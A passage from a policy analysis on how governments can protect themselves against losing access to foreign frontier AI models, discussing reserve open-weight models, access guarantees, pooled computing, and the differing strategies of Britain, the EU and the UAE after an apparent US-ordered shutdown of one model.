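Woodward and Rogoyski recommend several partial protections, since no single one is enough. Governments should start by planning for a loss of access. They should list a foreign shutdown in national risk registers, and operators of critical services should use two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, with an open-weight model in reserve. Staff should practise switching to the reserve model before they need it.

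In practice, only the United States and China produce frontier models, and few American allies would give a Chinese company sensitive work. Using two American suppliers protects a ministry if one of them fails, but both are under the authority of the same government. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request.

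Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3. A ministry that kept the model in reserve without suitable machines would have to rent them, perhaps from an American cloud company. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want governments to store the weights at home and buy enough computing power to run them.

They also want states to negotiate guarantees of access with the developer's home government, because the developer can't give them. An agreement could require published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and a remedy if access stops. The American AI Exports Program might be a place to start. It offers federal support to groups of companies that sell packages of AI technology abroad, according to CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026).

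Satellite navigation shows the weakness of guarantees of access to another country's technology. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. If Europeans didn't trust the United States with GPS, they have little reason to trust a promise about AI that nobody can enforce. A guarantee is more credible when the country receiving it has something to withhold in return, as the Netherlands could with ASML's machines, which are needed to produce advanced chips. Most small states have nothing comparable, so they have good reason to negotiate in groups.

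Pooling also lets small states afford more computing. European countries already share supercomputers through the EuroHPC programme, and the UAE financed a supercomputer in India that uses American chips. Sharing works well for research, where users can wait their turn, but less well as an emergency reserve, because an American shutdown would hit every member on the same day. A pool meant for emergencies therefore needs enough capacity to serve all its members at once, or an agreed order of priority.

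The last two layers are skilled people and ordinary security. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to train AI specialists and give them reasons to stay. They also warn against spending on AI at the expense of software updates and password controls. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude for most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. But AI-assisted campaigns so far have mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, which a government can fix without a frontier model.

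### Objections

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that export controls on AI can do harm even while they are failing, especially if models are improving quickly. They are replying to critics who think dependent states needn't worry because the controls will fail, as American controls on encryption did in the 1990s.

Others expect AI's hacking ability to level off, which would make an older model good enough for longer. Woodward and Rogoyski would welcome this but think it unwise to plan on it. They cite British tests in which the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best model from 18 months earlier.

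They expected Washington to use the same kind of power again after June. The September request about AISI supports that expectation, although it was not an export order, and Washington's use of that power in June might still have been a one-off.

Woodward and Rogoyski don't estimate what June's 18-day shutdown cost anyone, so a finance ministry can't tell how much protection is worth buying. If a similar shutdown happened every year, users would lose the newest model for about 5% of the time. A government that gave up American models to avoid this would use weaker ones all year. For most work, it is better to keep the American model and pay for a reserve, as Woodward and Rogoyski advise. The 5% average matters less for a system that must work during a dispute with Washington, because the shutdown would probably come when officials needed the model most.

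They also leave the order of spending unclear. They say spending on basic security buys more protection than spending on training models, but they don't compare security spending with buying machines for inference. A poor country might reasonably spend its first $50 million on security and have no reserve model.

### Britain, the European Union and the UAE

Britain, the EU and the UAE have each tried a different mixture of these protections.

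| | Main commitments | What they buy | What stays outside their control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £2 billion for public computing by 2030; £500 million for domestic AI firms; roughly $80 million a year for AISI | Early knowledge of some American models; machines for research and smaller models | Whether American companies share or sell their newest models |
| EU | A target of €200 billion in AI investment, including four or five gigafactories | Shared computing on European soil | Supply of chips; access to the best closed models |
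| UAE | About $148 billion invested at home and abroad since early 2024 | American chips and a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus | American export conditions, including limits on work with China |

Britain's AISI gives the government a close view of frontier models for far less than it would cost to build one. But testing a model doesn't guarantee that British users will have access to it. AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and British customers still lost access to the model three days after launch.

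AISI's own access is also uncertain. When Anthropic didn't submit Mythos 5.1 for pre-release testing in September, British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". That may be too pessimistic, since AISI did test GPT-6 Astra early and companies benefit when it finds flaws they have missed. Its access will probably last as long as companies find its testing useful and the US government doesn't object.

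Britain's partnerships with AI companies bring engineers and products into government but don't change who controls the models. Britain's public computing capacity is small by frontier standards. Its main AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about five megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. A group of British firms planned to use Isambard-AI for an open-weight national model due in late 2026, which could serve as a reserve.

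The European Union is buying computing power on a larger scale, but five gigafactories of 100,000 chips each would together have fewer chips than xAI's Colossus 2 data centre, which has 550,000. Industrial electricity also costs about twice as much in Europe as in the United States, which makes every training run there more expensive.

Unlike Britain, the EU has a home-grown developer with an international following, the French company Mistral. It publishes the weights of many of its models, and governments elsewhere have built on them. Commerce's letter to Anthropic couldn't have cut off access to Mistral's models, so a European ministry could use Mistral as a second supplier outside both the United States and China. However, Mistral's models are weaker, with scores that trail the frontier, and the company still needs American-designed chips.

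The AI Office's legal right to evaluate models is also stronger than AISI's voluntary access. But a company can stay out of the European market, and the right to evaluate a model does not include using it for defence. In September, ENISA reportedly still had no access to Mythos 5.1.

The UAE has gone furthest in trading political alignment for technology. It accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for an agreement with the United States that would give it more computing power than Britain or most EU members could build alone. *The new playbook for AI leadership* (Ray, Pan and Brens, 2026) attributes the country's progress to central coordination, long-term planning and state investment funds.

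This close relationship did not exempt the UAE from the 12 June order, which covered Emiratis along with all other foreigners. The first list of approved users contained only American organisations. The UAE had negotiated mainly for chips and data centres, which can keep running Falcon or a downloaded model during a shutdown but can't restore access to a closed model whose weights are in the United States. A country that wants assured use of a closed model would have to negotiate for the model itself, preferably with a copy on its own machines. The US government would have good reason to refuse, because it couldn't take the copy back.
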